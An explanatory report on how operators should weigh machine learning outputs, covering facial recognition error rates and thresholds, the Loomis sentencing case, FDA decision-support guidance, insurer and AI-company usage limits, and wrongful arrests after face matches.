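# Limits on the use of machine learning outputs, and how operators should check them before acting

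## What does a model's output tell an operator, and what does it leave out?

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program, the model, finds patterns in a large set of examples and applies them to new cases. Police forces use models to look for wanted people in crowds. Hospitals use them to pick out scans that may show disease, and courts, child protection agencies, employers and law firms use them to rank people or draft text. In most of these settings, the model returns a result, the output, to a person, the operator, who decides what to do next. The provider is the organisation that supplies the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a police force or a hospital.

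The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, lists three kinds of output in its *Definitions*: a prediction (this borrower will not default), a recommendation (this reader would like that article) and a classification (this email is spam). Operators now also receive ranked lists of possible matches, text or code from language models, and actions proposed by software agents. The ICO distinguishes the output from the decision, which is what somebody does after weighing the output with whatever else they know. The two merge only when software carries out the action without anyone reviewing the output.

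An output about a person is often a "statistically informed guess", in the words of the ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023). The regulator wants organisations to record that such outputs are guesses and which system produced them, so that nobody later reads them as fact. Some outputs, such as a label marking a social media post as offensive, are weaker still because no test can establish whether they are right. A model that sorts posts this way can at best reproduce the average opinion of the people who labelled its examples, so high accuracy means only that it agrees with them.

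### How a face becomes an alert

Facial recognition, for example, has three steps, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office. The system finds a face in an image, converts its features into a numerical template, and compares that template with those of known people. The comparison produces a similarity score. In live facial recognition, the image comes from a street camera and the known people are on a watchlist. The system alerts an officer when the score passes a threshold that someone has set in advance.

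The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) shows how much the choice of threshold matters. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, had footage from 2022 of 401 people recruited to walk repeatedly past police cameras among ordinary crowds in London and Cardiff. It used the Corsight model to compare the footage with about 180,000 custody photographs. At a threshold of 45, the model recognised recruits who were on the watchlist on 93.8% of their walks. When the laboratory took them off the list, 1.20% of their walks still set off a false alert. Raising the threshold to 63, with the same model and faces, eliminated these false alerts but reduced recognition to 83.1%.

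The recognition rate also depends on the input. At a threshold of 55, it ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another day at Piccadilly Circus.

Someone has to choose the match threshold for a facial recognition system, and Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives an unusually open account of how one force did it. The police chief scientific adviser advised against going below 50 without an exceptional operational need, and saw no support for going above 55, because the system would then miss offenders who threaten the public. Lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 would have raised identifications by 1.7 percentage points and false alarms by 0.23 points. The adviser thought this was not necessarily worthwhile, and Essex stayed at 55.

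Britain's Police National Database lets investigators compare a suspect's photograph with millions of custody images. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs raised the threshold for suggesting a match in 2024, after tests found that wrong suggestions were more likely for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the lost leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. An investigator searching with the same photograph could have received a candidate at the lower threshold and none at the higher one, even though the evidence had not changed.

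### How often is a flag right?

A false positive is a case the system flags by mistake, and a false negative is a case it should have flagged but did not. Two rates describe how often these errors happen. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases the system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of all other cases it flags by mistake.

Neither rate answers the operator's question, which starts from a flag and asks whether it is right. The answer is the positive predictive value (also called precision): the share of flagged cases that truly are what the flag indicates. To work it out one also needs the base rate, meaning how common the thing sought is among the cases to which the deployer applies the system. With *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate:

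**Positive predictive value = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))**

Suppose that 1% of people have some condition, and that a system flags 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who do not. Among 10,000 people, 100 have the condition and the system flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900, so only about 15% of its 585 flags are right. If the same system were used, with the same error rates, at a clinic where 20% of patients had the condition, about 82% of its flags would be right.

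Overall accuracy does not show this. The system in the example classifies about 95% of the 10,000 people correctly, but one that never flagged anybody would classify 99% correctly. Similarly, the ICO notes that if 90% of the messages in an inbox are spam, a filter that throws everything away is 90% accurate.

Official figures can make it easy to mistake sensitivity for predictive value. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the Police National Database, a search returns the right person more than 99% of the time if that person's photograph is in the database. An investigator looking at a candidate's face does not know whether the right person's photograph is there. The 99% figure does not measure predictive value, which is the share of candidates who are the right person.

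The table applies the formula to the National Physical Laboratory's results for Corsight. It assumes a watchlist of 18,000 faces and a hypothetical crowd in which one passer-by in 5,000 is on the watchlist. The two middle columns show the laboratory's figures, with false alerts scaled down from its larger test list.

| Threshold | Listed people recognised | False alerts among everyone else | Alerts that would be right |
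|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | about 14% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | about 26% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | about 50% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | about 78% |

These numbers are rough, because the row for 55 is based on only seven false alerts in the test and the row for 60 on two. They still show why the trade-off in Essex was less even than it looks. The 1.7 points apply to people on the watchlist, who make up two in every 10,000 of this crowd, while the 0.23 points apply to the other 9,998. Even after scaling for the smaller list, a threshold of 51 would produce about two extra false alarms per 10,000 passers-by and find one extra wanted person per 300,000 or so.

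If a model returns a probability, the operator needs to know whether it is calibrated. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the cases to which it assigns 70% turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. A similarity score is not a probability, so an alert at a threshold of 55 does not mean a 55% chance that the officer has found the right person. About half of such alerts would be right in the crowd above, and about 9% would be right in a crowd with a tenth as many wanted people.

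Even a well-calibrated model can become less accurate over time. The ICO warns of drift, which happens when the population changes or people adapt to the system, so that a model that fitted last year's customers no longer fits the current ones.

Averages also hide differences between groups. With the threshold at 40 and the full list of 180,000 faces, the National Physical Laboratory recorded false alerts on 10.24% of walks by Black women and 0.24% of walks by White women. At that setting, an alert about a Black woman deserves much more doubt than the overall rate suggests. At a threshold of 55, there were too few false alerts to compare groups.

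### One trial, several error rates

Between 22 June and 31 October 2026, police in Western Australia sent out camera vans 100 times in the country's first trial of live facial recognition on such a scale. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the final count: 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts, 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts. The force divides the incorrect alerts by the number of scans to get an error rate of 0.00065%, but 3.1% of the alerts were incorrect.

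The gap was just as wide in the force's interim figures, which Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reported after three months. The system had made 905,117 scans and raised 209 alerts, eight of which were wrong. Those errors were 0.0009% of scans and 3.8% of alerts.

Both calculations are correct. The first gives somebody about to walk past the van the chance of a mistaken stop, and the second is the one an officer needs after receiving an alert. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article on the trial, asks forces to publish both, along with the police interventions that followed and any serious errors discovered later.

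Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia, quoted in Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026), argued that the true error rate would be known only once the 122 people had been to court, and that it would be 50% if half of them escaped conviction. This confuses misidentification with acquittal, since a camera can correctly identify a wanted man whom a jury then acquits. But Rowlings is right that a correct match doesn't establish guilt.

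The Metropolitan Police received 2,077 live facial recognition alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were true, according to POST. The force's own announcement, *Live facial recognition helping to make the capital safer*, puts false alerts at 0.0003% of more than three million faces. British Transport Police began a pilot in London stations in February 2026 with the same algorithm, NEC's NeoFace M40. By late June it had scanned more than 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was false, as the campaign group Big Brother Watch reported in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). That is also a false alert for about 0.0003% of faces scanned, even though only about 0.5% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts were false. One alert is too few to support a rate, but an officer in the pilot could not have told from the 0.0003% figure how likely an alert was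 to be false.

Western Australia's published results do not include a count of people on the watchlist who walked past without setting off an alert, so nobody can calculate the system's sensitivity in the street. The force would struggle to produce this count because it does not know who was in the crowd and the system deletes every face that fails to match. The National Physical Laboratory could measure sensitivity only because it knew when its recruits were walking by.

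### What an operator may do with an output

Even a perfect score would not establish what the operator may do about it. That depends on use limits, which are rules that restrict what an output may be used for, how much weight it may carry or who may act on it. In the Western Australia Police Force, for example, an officer may not arrest somebody, or use any other police power, based on an alert alone. This is a sole-basis rule, a use limit that forbids acting on an output when nothing else supports the action. The Home Office sets a similar limit for the Police National Database, where investigators must treat search results as intelligence, not as evidence, and look for corroboration before they act. Such rules have not always worked, and police in several places have arrested the wrong person after a face match.

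The term resembles an older one from data protection. In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted privacy guidelines that include a "Use Limitation Principle". Under paragraph 10, organisations should not disclose or use personal data for purposes other than those they specified when collecting it, unless the person consents or the law authorises it. The OECD (2013) kept this wording when it revised the guidelines.

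The OECD principle governs data, while a use limit governs what people do with a model's output. For example, the principle applies to whether the police may put a custody photograph on a watchlist. If the law allows that, the principle doesn't help an officer on the street decide whether an alert justifies a question, a search or an arrest. The two can overlap, because the ICO counts an output about an identifiable person as personal data in its own right. But a model that predicts when a jet engine will fail may involve no personal data, and an airline may still want a rule about who can ground a plane based on its prediction.

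### Accepting and rejecting

A use limit works only if operators can stay skeptical of an output, and people often find this hard. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output and discount evidence against it. It leads to commission errors, in which the operator acts on a wrong output, and omission errors, in which the operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it. An officer who detains a lookalike makes a commission error. An officer who misses a wanted man walking past because the tablet gave no alert makes an omission error. The absence of an alert is also an output, and operators can trust it too much. Experiments have measured how often both errors happen, with widely varying results.

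Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance, which gets less attention, means rejecting correct ones. An override is any decision by an operator to depart from the output, whether or not that decision is right.

| | Operator accepts the output | Operator rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Sound reliance: the model helped | Under-reliance: the operator threw away a correct answer |
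| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance: a commission or omission error | Sound override: the operator caught the mistake |

The table sorts cases by outcome and doesn't show how carefully anyone checked them. An officer who accepts every alert without reading it is counted in the top left-hand box whenever the system is right. In Western Australia that would have been 97% of the time, and at least 91 of the 100 deployments had no wrong alerts. In the medical example above, accepting every flag would produce a wrong answer for 85% of them. A high rate of agreement between operator and model is therefore weak evidence that anyone is checking.

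Rejecting a wrong output guarantees the right answer only when the choice is yes or no. In a diagnosis, where there are many possible answers, a doctor can correctly reject the model's suggestion and then settle on a different wrong one.

It also matters what action the operator takes based on the output. Western Australia's police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that each of the nine incorrect alerts led to a conversation and some questions, but none led to an arrest, Infobae reports. The officers accepted a wrong output as a reason to stop someone, but rejected it as a reason to go further. Whether they relied too much on the alerts depends on how much an alert should justify.

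## What may an output be used for, and who sets the limit?

An officer who receives an alert rarely decides alone how much it should justify. A legislature, a court, a regulator, the provider or the deployer has usually written a rule beforehand. These use limits fall into four kinds:

- A limit on purpose restricts the tasks for which a deployer may use an output.
- A limit on weight restricts how far an output may support a decision.
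- A limit on who decides reserves the decision for a particular sort of person, such as a licensed doctor.
- A ban keeps a system out of a decision altogether, whatever other evidence there is and whoever reviews it.

Several limits can apply to one output. A hospital might use a risk score only for adults, treat a high score only as a reason for further tests, and leave the diagnosis to a doctor.

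### Limits on purpose

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the provider sets a system's intended purpose, which is the use, context and conditions it specifies in the instructions for use, the technical documentation and the sales material. A provider that advertises a tool for ranking job applicants therefore cannot avoid responsibility for that use by stating a narrower purpose in the manual.

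The Act sets extra duties for high-risk systems, which include many that employers, lenders, schools and police forces use. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose, how accurate it was in testing, and which foreseeable uses could endanger people's health, safety or rights. The deployer must follow those instructions, and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover if it doesn't. These duties will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

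Under the EU AI Act, a deployer that changes a system's purpose can become its provider. If a company uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants, the Act treats the company as the provider of a high-risk system and makes it responsible for the testing and documentation.

Before the Act, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu, Zaldivar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that developers supply a short document with each model, called a model card, containing test results for different groups of people and a list of "out-of-scope" uses. The idea for the list came from warning labels on food and toys. One of the paper's sample cards, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, rules out using it to judge emotion, because the people who labelled the images recorded only what the faces looked like. But model cards are not binding, so an employer could read that card and still use the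 model to score how cheerful its staff are.

Several documents now serve the purpose of the model card. The big AI companies publish long "system cards" with their main models. These mostly cover tests of ability and safety, while restrictions on use are in a separate policy that customers must accept. The AI Act's instructions for use are the closest legal equivalent to the model card's list of out-of-scope uses, since a deployer can be fined for ignoring them.

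### Limits on weight: *State v. Loomis*

The best-known limit on how much weight an output may be given comes from *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin Supreme Court case in which a limit on the output's purpose had already failed. In 2013 prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent.

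Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending from a person's criminal file and an interview. Northpointe designed the tool to help corrections departments place offenders and plan their treatment. COMPAS rates the risks of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending, each from one to ten. Loomis was rated high risk on all three.

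The report included a warning against using the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether the offender goes to prison. The prosecutor asked the judge to use them anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history, his record under supervision and the risk scores. Loomis received six years in prison and five under supervision.

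Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. An expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment, and that the court did not know whether the tool compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge replied that he had used the scores to corroborate his own findings and would have passed the same sentence without them.

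The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use COMPAS scores. A judge may consider a score when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, or setting the terms of probation. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the deciding factor on supervision, and the judge must explain what else supports the sentence.

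In practice, deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community often means deciding whether to send that offender to prison. The judge in Loomis's case decided both when he ruled out probation.

The court also required written warnings beside every score:

- Northpointe keeps its method secret, so courts cannot see how the tool weighs each factor.
- The scores rest on group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual.
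- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Northpointe developed it to help the Department of Corrections with decisions made after sentencing.

*State v. Loomis* (2017), a *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, gives reason to doubt that this would work. It argues that telling judges to be skeptical "does little to tell judges how much to discount these assessments". For example, the fourth warning mentions "questions" raised by studies but does not name the studies or give their results. One of them, by the news organisation ProPublica, found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputed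 the analysis. The comment adds that judges may anchor on a high score and give a harsher sentence without noticing its influence.

Some of the warnings also give a judge no way to tell whether the scores are too high or too low, such as the warning that nobody has tested the tool on Wisconsin's population. Even ProPublica's figure would not settle how much to discount one defendant's score, because it describes people who did not reoffend, and the judge doesn't know whether this defendant will.

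A second critique, *Algorithmic Injustice*, objects that the court offered only a series of warning labels to stop judges relying too heavily on the tool. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* but wanted more than labels. She wrote in her concurrence that a judge who considers such a tool must set out "a meaningful process of reasoning" on the record. That record would at least give an appeal court something to examine.

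Defendants cannot easily show that a judge has broken the *Loomis* limits. In Wisconsin, a defendant must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor. If the judge lists other reasons for the sentence and adds that the score made no difference, the defendant has little evidence to use.

### Software that a doctor can second-guess

Congress took a different approach to medical software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. It made weight part of the test for whether a product needs regulating at all. Software that supports clinical decisions escapes regulation as a medical device if it meets all four of these criteria:

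1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

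*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, applies the criteria. The guidance is not binding, and a developer may meet the fourth criterion in other ways. But FDA recommends that developers state which patients the software is for, list the information it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it and on whose data. The software should also point out missing or unexpected values in a patient's data. FDA recommends providing this information whether or not the product is proprietary. A doctor would then know whether the software was tested on patients like their own. Thompson said the sentencing court lacked the equivalent information about COMPAS.

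The agency also considers urgency, reasoning that a doctor making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test can therefore go unregulated, but the same software is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. A sepsis alarm is a device for the same reason. The agency argues that automation bias increases under time pressure, but cites only a 2004 conference paper for this.

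The guidance replaced a version from 2022. The agency published it on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January (Faruq and Deoras, 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*). The agency did not seek public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size.

The main change concerns software that gives a single answer. In 2022 the agency held that software failed the third criterion if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment rather than a list of options. It still reads the law that way, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules when only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a tool may now recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision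 Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not explained how developers should judge when only one option is appropriate.

The agency also moved its objection to urgent uses from the third criterion to the fourth, which has little practical effect. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, calls the updates incremental. But the change on single answers removes one aid to review, because a doctor who sees one option instead of three ranked ones has to think of alternatives to compare it with unprompted.

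The deeper weakness of the test is that it regulates the developer's intentions. If a product fails, its developer must meet the rules for medical devices. But the test doesn't require doctors to open the explanation in a product that passes, so software can qualify because doctors could check its advice, even if they never do.

### Limits on who decides

Some limits specify who must make the decision. Health insurers often refuse to pay for treatment on the grounds that it is not medically necessary, and several US states now restrict the use of software in these decisions.

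California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, sets one of the strictest limits on the use of outputs. Health plans and insurers may not let software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Software may still approve treatment and prepare the file that the physician reads. A plan that wilfully breaks the law commits a crime.

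Other states have chosen weaker wording. Nebraska's LB 77, in force since January 2026, forbids insurers from using an algorithm as the sole basis for a denial. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

AI companies impose similar limits by contract. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets rules for customers who use its models to make recommendations in 11 "high-risk areas", including medicine, law, credit, hiring, housing and public benefits. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" each recommendation before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output, any licence the law requires, and the power to change the recommendation. The reviewer also remains responsible for the result. The customer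 must tell the person affected that AI was involved.

Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) reports that this version took effect on 12 November 2026. According to Anthropic's 2025 *Usage Policy Update*, the previous version's high-risk requirements covered only outputs that consumers see, not dealings between businesses. The current policy has no such exception, so it also covers an insurer whose staff use a model internally to decide claims.

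Like California, Anthropic treats decisions in a person's favour differently from decisions against them. Where the law allows, its customers may pay an insurance claim, approve care that a clinician has ordered or grant a public benefit without human review. A partial approval doesn't qualify, because it also refuses part of what the person asked for. Reviewers can therefore focus on decisions where a mistake would hurt the person concerned, though the organisation still pays for wrong approvals.

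OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are shorter and looser. They prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" and list 12 such areas, but do not specify what the reviewer must know or be able to change. The standard is higher for professional advice. Nobody may build or offer tools that give others tailored advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The 2025 wording, quoted in Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, prohibited the "provision" of such advice. The new wording makes it clearer that the rule is aimed at people who build tools for others, not at people who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms.

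Both companies can cut off a customer who breaks these rules, and Anthropic may first warn the customer or slow its access. According to Marks & Clerk, a business that runs a chatbot on Anthropic's models may also be responsible for what its own users do with it. But these are agreements between a company and its customers, so an applicant whom a landlord rejects without human review will generally have no claim under them. A patient in California, by contrast, can complain to a regulator.

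### Bans

A ban removes the need to decide how much weight an output deserves. For example, Anthropic does not let customers use its models to "make or suggest decisions in law enforcement or criminal justice processes", including decisions to arrest, charge or sentence. Because the ban covers suggestions, it applies even when a human reviews the output. A customer could not use one of Anthropic's models to give a judge a score like the one in Loomis's case, even with warnings. Courts and police may still use the models for legal research.

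OpenAI prohibits real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, and other law enforcement uses need its approval. Police camera vans in Western Australia do this kind of identification, but they run on other companies' software.

The companies can also relax their own bans. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, and OpenAI grants exceptions case by case. Only legislators can change the bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which have applied since February 2025. Fines for a breach can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

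### When a second reason is too easy to find

The sole-basis rule, which forbids acting on an output alone, is the most common limit on how much weight an output may be given. It is often badly drafted, because it usually leaves open how good the other support for an action must be.

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to flag possible fraud, and half of its flags are right. The office may not suspend payments solely because of a flag. A caseworker notices that one flagged claimant moved house last year, records this as a second reason and suspends the payments. But the model already takes changes of address into account. Say that all the rightly flagged claimants have moved recently, and so have 95% of the wrongly flagged ones. With *p* for the chance that the flag was right before the caseworker looked, *a* for the share of right flags that come with the second fact, and *b* for the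 share of wrong flags that do:

**Chance that the flag is right = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)**

The house move raises the chance from 50% to 51%. If the caseworker had instead found undeclared wages in payroll records, and only 5% of wrongly flagged claimants had any, the chance would have risen to 95%. Both facts satisfy the rule, but the wages are stronger evidence because they would probably be absent if the flag were wrong.

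The same problem arises in *Loomis*, where the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that "other independent factors" supported the sentence, including Loomis's criminal history and his record under supervision. But COMPAS draws on the criminal file, and the opinion quotes the Department of Corrections' explanation that a history of failure under supervision helps raise the violence score. To that extent, the judge counted the same facts twice, once directly and once through the score. The seriousness of the crime was a separate reason, though it bears more on what punishment Loomis deserved than on whether he would reoffend.

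The wording of the rule makes a large difference:

| Rule | What it forbids | What satisfies the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, sentencing | A risk score as the determinative factor | Other reasons, which may overlap with the score |
| Nebraska, health cover | An algorithm as the sole basis for a denial | Any second basis |
| OpenAI, crime prediction | Predictions "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling" | Any fact of another kind |
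| EU AI Act, crime prediction | Predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits | For tools that support a human assessment, objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a crime |
| California, health cover | Software denying care | A decision by a competent clinician who has considered the patient's records |

OpenAI and the EU forbid nearly the same thing, but the EU makes an exception when an investigator already has certain kinds of evidence, which might include a witness but would not include a previous address.

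Another way to tighten a sole-basis rule is to require independent evidence, which neither comes from the output nor changes because of it, and to exclude facts the model has already used. This would rule out the house move as evidence, but the caseworker would have to know what went into the model, and a provider may keep that secret.

A stricter rule would require the other evidence to justify the action by itself. The output could start an inquiry but could not count towards its result. The rule suits an anonymous tip or a fraud flag, where a wrong accusation does serious harm and investigators can look for more evidence. It would be wasteful in a clinic, where a doctor would have to ignore a well-tested score even when it was the best evidence available.

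Any of these rules can be combined with Abrahamson's proposal that the decision-maker write down how the output affected the decision. The record is most useful if the person also writes down a provisional view before seeing the output. The judge in Loomis's case said only afterwards that the score had made no difference, when nobody could check whether that was true.

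## Why has the rule that a face match is only a lead not prevented wrongful arrests?

American police have worked for years under a rule that a facial recognition match cannot be the sole basis for an arrest. New York's current version, in the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), is typical. Under it, a possible match "shall be treated as an investigative lead only" and does not by itself give police probable cause, the reasonable grounds they need for an arrest.

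Police across the country have nonetheless arrested at least 15 people since 2019 after a search returned the wrong face, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group. The ACLU (2026) told a Maryland police chief in a letter that in most of the known cases, officers had received a warning like New York's and made the arrest anyway. Many of these officers did have something besides the match, usually another person's opinion that the two faces looked alike.

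### From a camera image to a warrant

The camera vans described earlier scan passing crowds for known people. In these wrongful arrest cases, an investigator starts with a picture of an unknown person, often from a shop's security camera, and searches a database for a name.

In New York, the investigator sends the picture (the probe image) to a specialist unit. A specialist there may crop, rotate or brighten it before running it against photographs of people who have been arrested or are on parole. The software scores each stored photograph for similarity and returns a pool of candidates. The specialist compares each candidate with the probe image by eye, checking features such as ears, hairline, scars and tattoos. Other specialists review the choice and a supervisor approves it. The investigator then receives a "possible match report", which repeats that the match is not probable cause.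 The investigator must find corroborating evidence before making an arrest.

The policy does not define corroborating evidence. Investigators often show a witness a photo line-up, which mixes the candidate's picture with several others, called fillers, or compare the candidate with the footage themselves. If either check seems to confirm the match, they ask a judge for a warrant.

The NYPD also states that it has never arrested anyone "solely based on facial recognition results". The ACLU's list of wrongful arrests includes Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in April 2025. The NYPD's statement can still be true, because according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a Florida lawsuit, a line-up or some other visual identification followed the facial recognition search in every case on the list.

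### Why a wrong match looks right

The software ranks photographs by how closely they resemble the image police submit, so the top candidate will look like the culprit even when it is somebody else. If the culprit's photograph is not in the database, every candidate is wrong. A bigger database makes a close lookalike more likely. FACES, a database that police across Florida share, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If one stranger's photograph in a million resembled the culprit closely enough to fool a detective, FACES would contain about 38 such photographs.

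People are poor at spotting these errors. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn, Schmid and colleagues (2015) gave students lists of candidates produced by software that screens passport applications, and asked them whether the person in a new photograph was on the list. The students were wrong more than half the time with adults' faces and more than 60% of the time with children's. Passport officers who used the software every day did no better. Specially trained examiners were more accurate than both groups by 20 percentage points. The ACLU puts the average error rate of professional examiners on simulated searches at about 30%.

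These rates combine different mistakes. Some participants missed a person who was on the list, which in a police search would let a culprit go. Only picking the wrong person can lead to a wrongful arrest, so the rates do not mean that half of all police comparisons would accuse an innocent person. They do show that daily practice with the software is not enough to prevent mistakes.

Knowing what the computer decided makes the comparison even less independent. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how alike pairs of faces were. Some first saw a label giving an earlier decision on whether the faces belonged to the same person. The labels didn't change how well volunteers could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, but a "same person" label made them more likely to call a pair a match, whether or not the faces matched.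 A detective who opens a possible match report has seen such a label, and so have the colleagues who review the choice, so three approvals of one match are much weaker evidence than three separate identifications.

A line-up can also fail to catch a false match. Officers choose fillers who resemble the suspect, but the suspect is there because the software found a resemblance to the culprit. Even an innocent suspect is therefore likely to look more like the person the witness remembers than the fillers do. Detroit's police chief acknowledged in 2023 that this can taint a line-up.

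Suppose a suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty before a line-up, whether police found them through a face match or an anonymous tip, and that witnesses pick the real culprit 70% of the time. If the suspect came from a tip, a witness might pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time. By the formula from the benefits example, a positive identification would then raise the chance of guilt to 88%. If the suspect came from a face match, an innocent suspect would probably be a lookalike, whom witnesses might pick 50% of the time, and the same identification would raise the chance only to 58%. These numbers are invented, but an identification is weaker evidence whenever witnesses are more likely to pick an innocent suspect, even if they are just as honest and certain.

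Even a criminal record may add little evidence that a match is correct. New York searches only arrest and parole photographs, so everyone its software can return has been arrested before, including anyone it matches wrongly.

### Five arrests and the records that contradicted them

In October 2018 a man stole watches from a boutique in Detroit. A face recognition search returned an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, and a security contractor who had seen only footage of the theft picked him out of a line-up. Police arrested him at home in January 2020, in front of his family. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) reports that they held him overnight before showing him stills from the shop, and that he replied, "No, this is not me." A video he had posted online while driving home from work placed him elsewhere at the time of the theft. The police had not asked him for an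 alibi, and he found the video only after his release.

Someone outside the police ran the facial recognition search that led to Kimberlee Williams's arrest. An impostor had withdrawn thousands of dollars from other people's accounts at bank branches in Maryland in December 2019 and January 2020. The bank's investigator sent out an alert, and an unknown respondent suggested Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, after using facial recognition. The investigator then told a detective in Anne Arundel County that "the impostor was recognized as Kimberlee Williams", without mentioning the software. The detective copied those words into a police report, compared Williams's old arrest photographs with the footage, and applied for a warrant.

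By then the match looked like an identification by a person. The Anne Arundel detective did not know that anyone had used facial recognition, so a rule about it could not have helped, and the county had no such rule at the time. But the detective had reason to question the identification. A detective in a neighbouring county wrote in April 2020 that it was unclear how the bank had identified Williams, and that the police would need a "separate verification". The Anne Arundel detective already had records showing addresses and arrests in Oklahoma and Ohio, and no contact with Maryland. Facebook posts also placed Williams in Oklahoma. According to the ACLU, nobody followed up on any of this before she was arrested in June 2021 and spent six months in jail.

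In July 2025 police arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee over a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Facial recognition had suggested her name, and a Fargo detective decided that her photograph looked like the woman on the bank's cameras. Her bank records showed that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Her lawyer produced them after the arrest, and she spent about five months in jail before prosecutors dropped the case.

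**Jalil Richardson.** In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car in a grocery store parking lot and later learned it was stolen. The sheriff's office ran footage of the seller through facial recognition, which returned Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match". Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* quotes him as saying nobody tried to find out whether he had even been in Florida. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

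The sheriff's office disputes that facial recognition was the deciding factor. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* found only one other technique, a photo line-up that investigators showed to the buyer and the buyer's brother.

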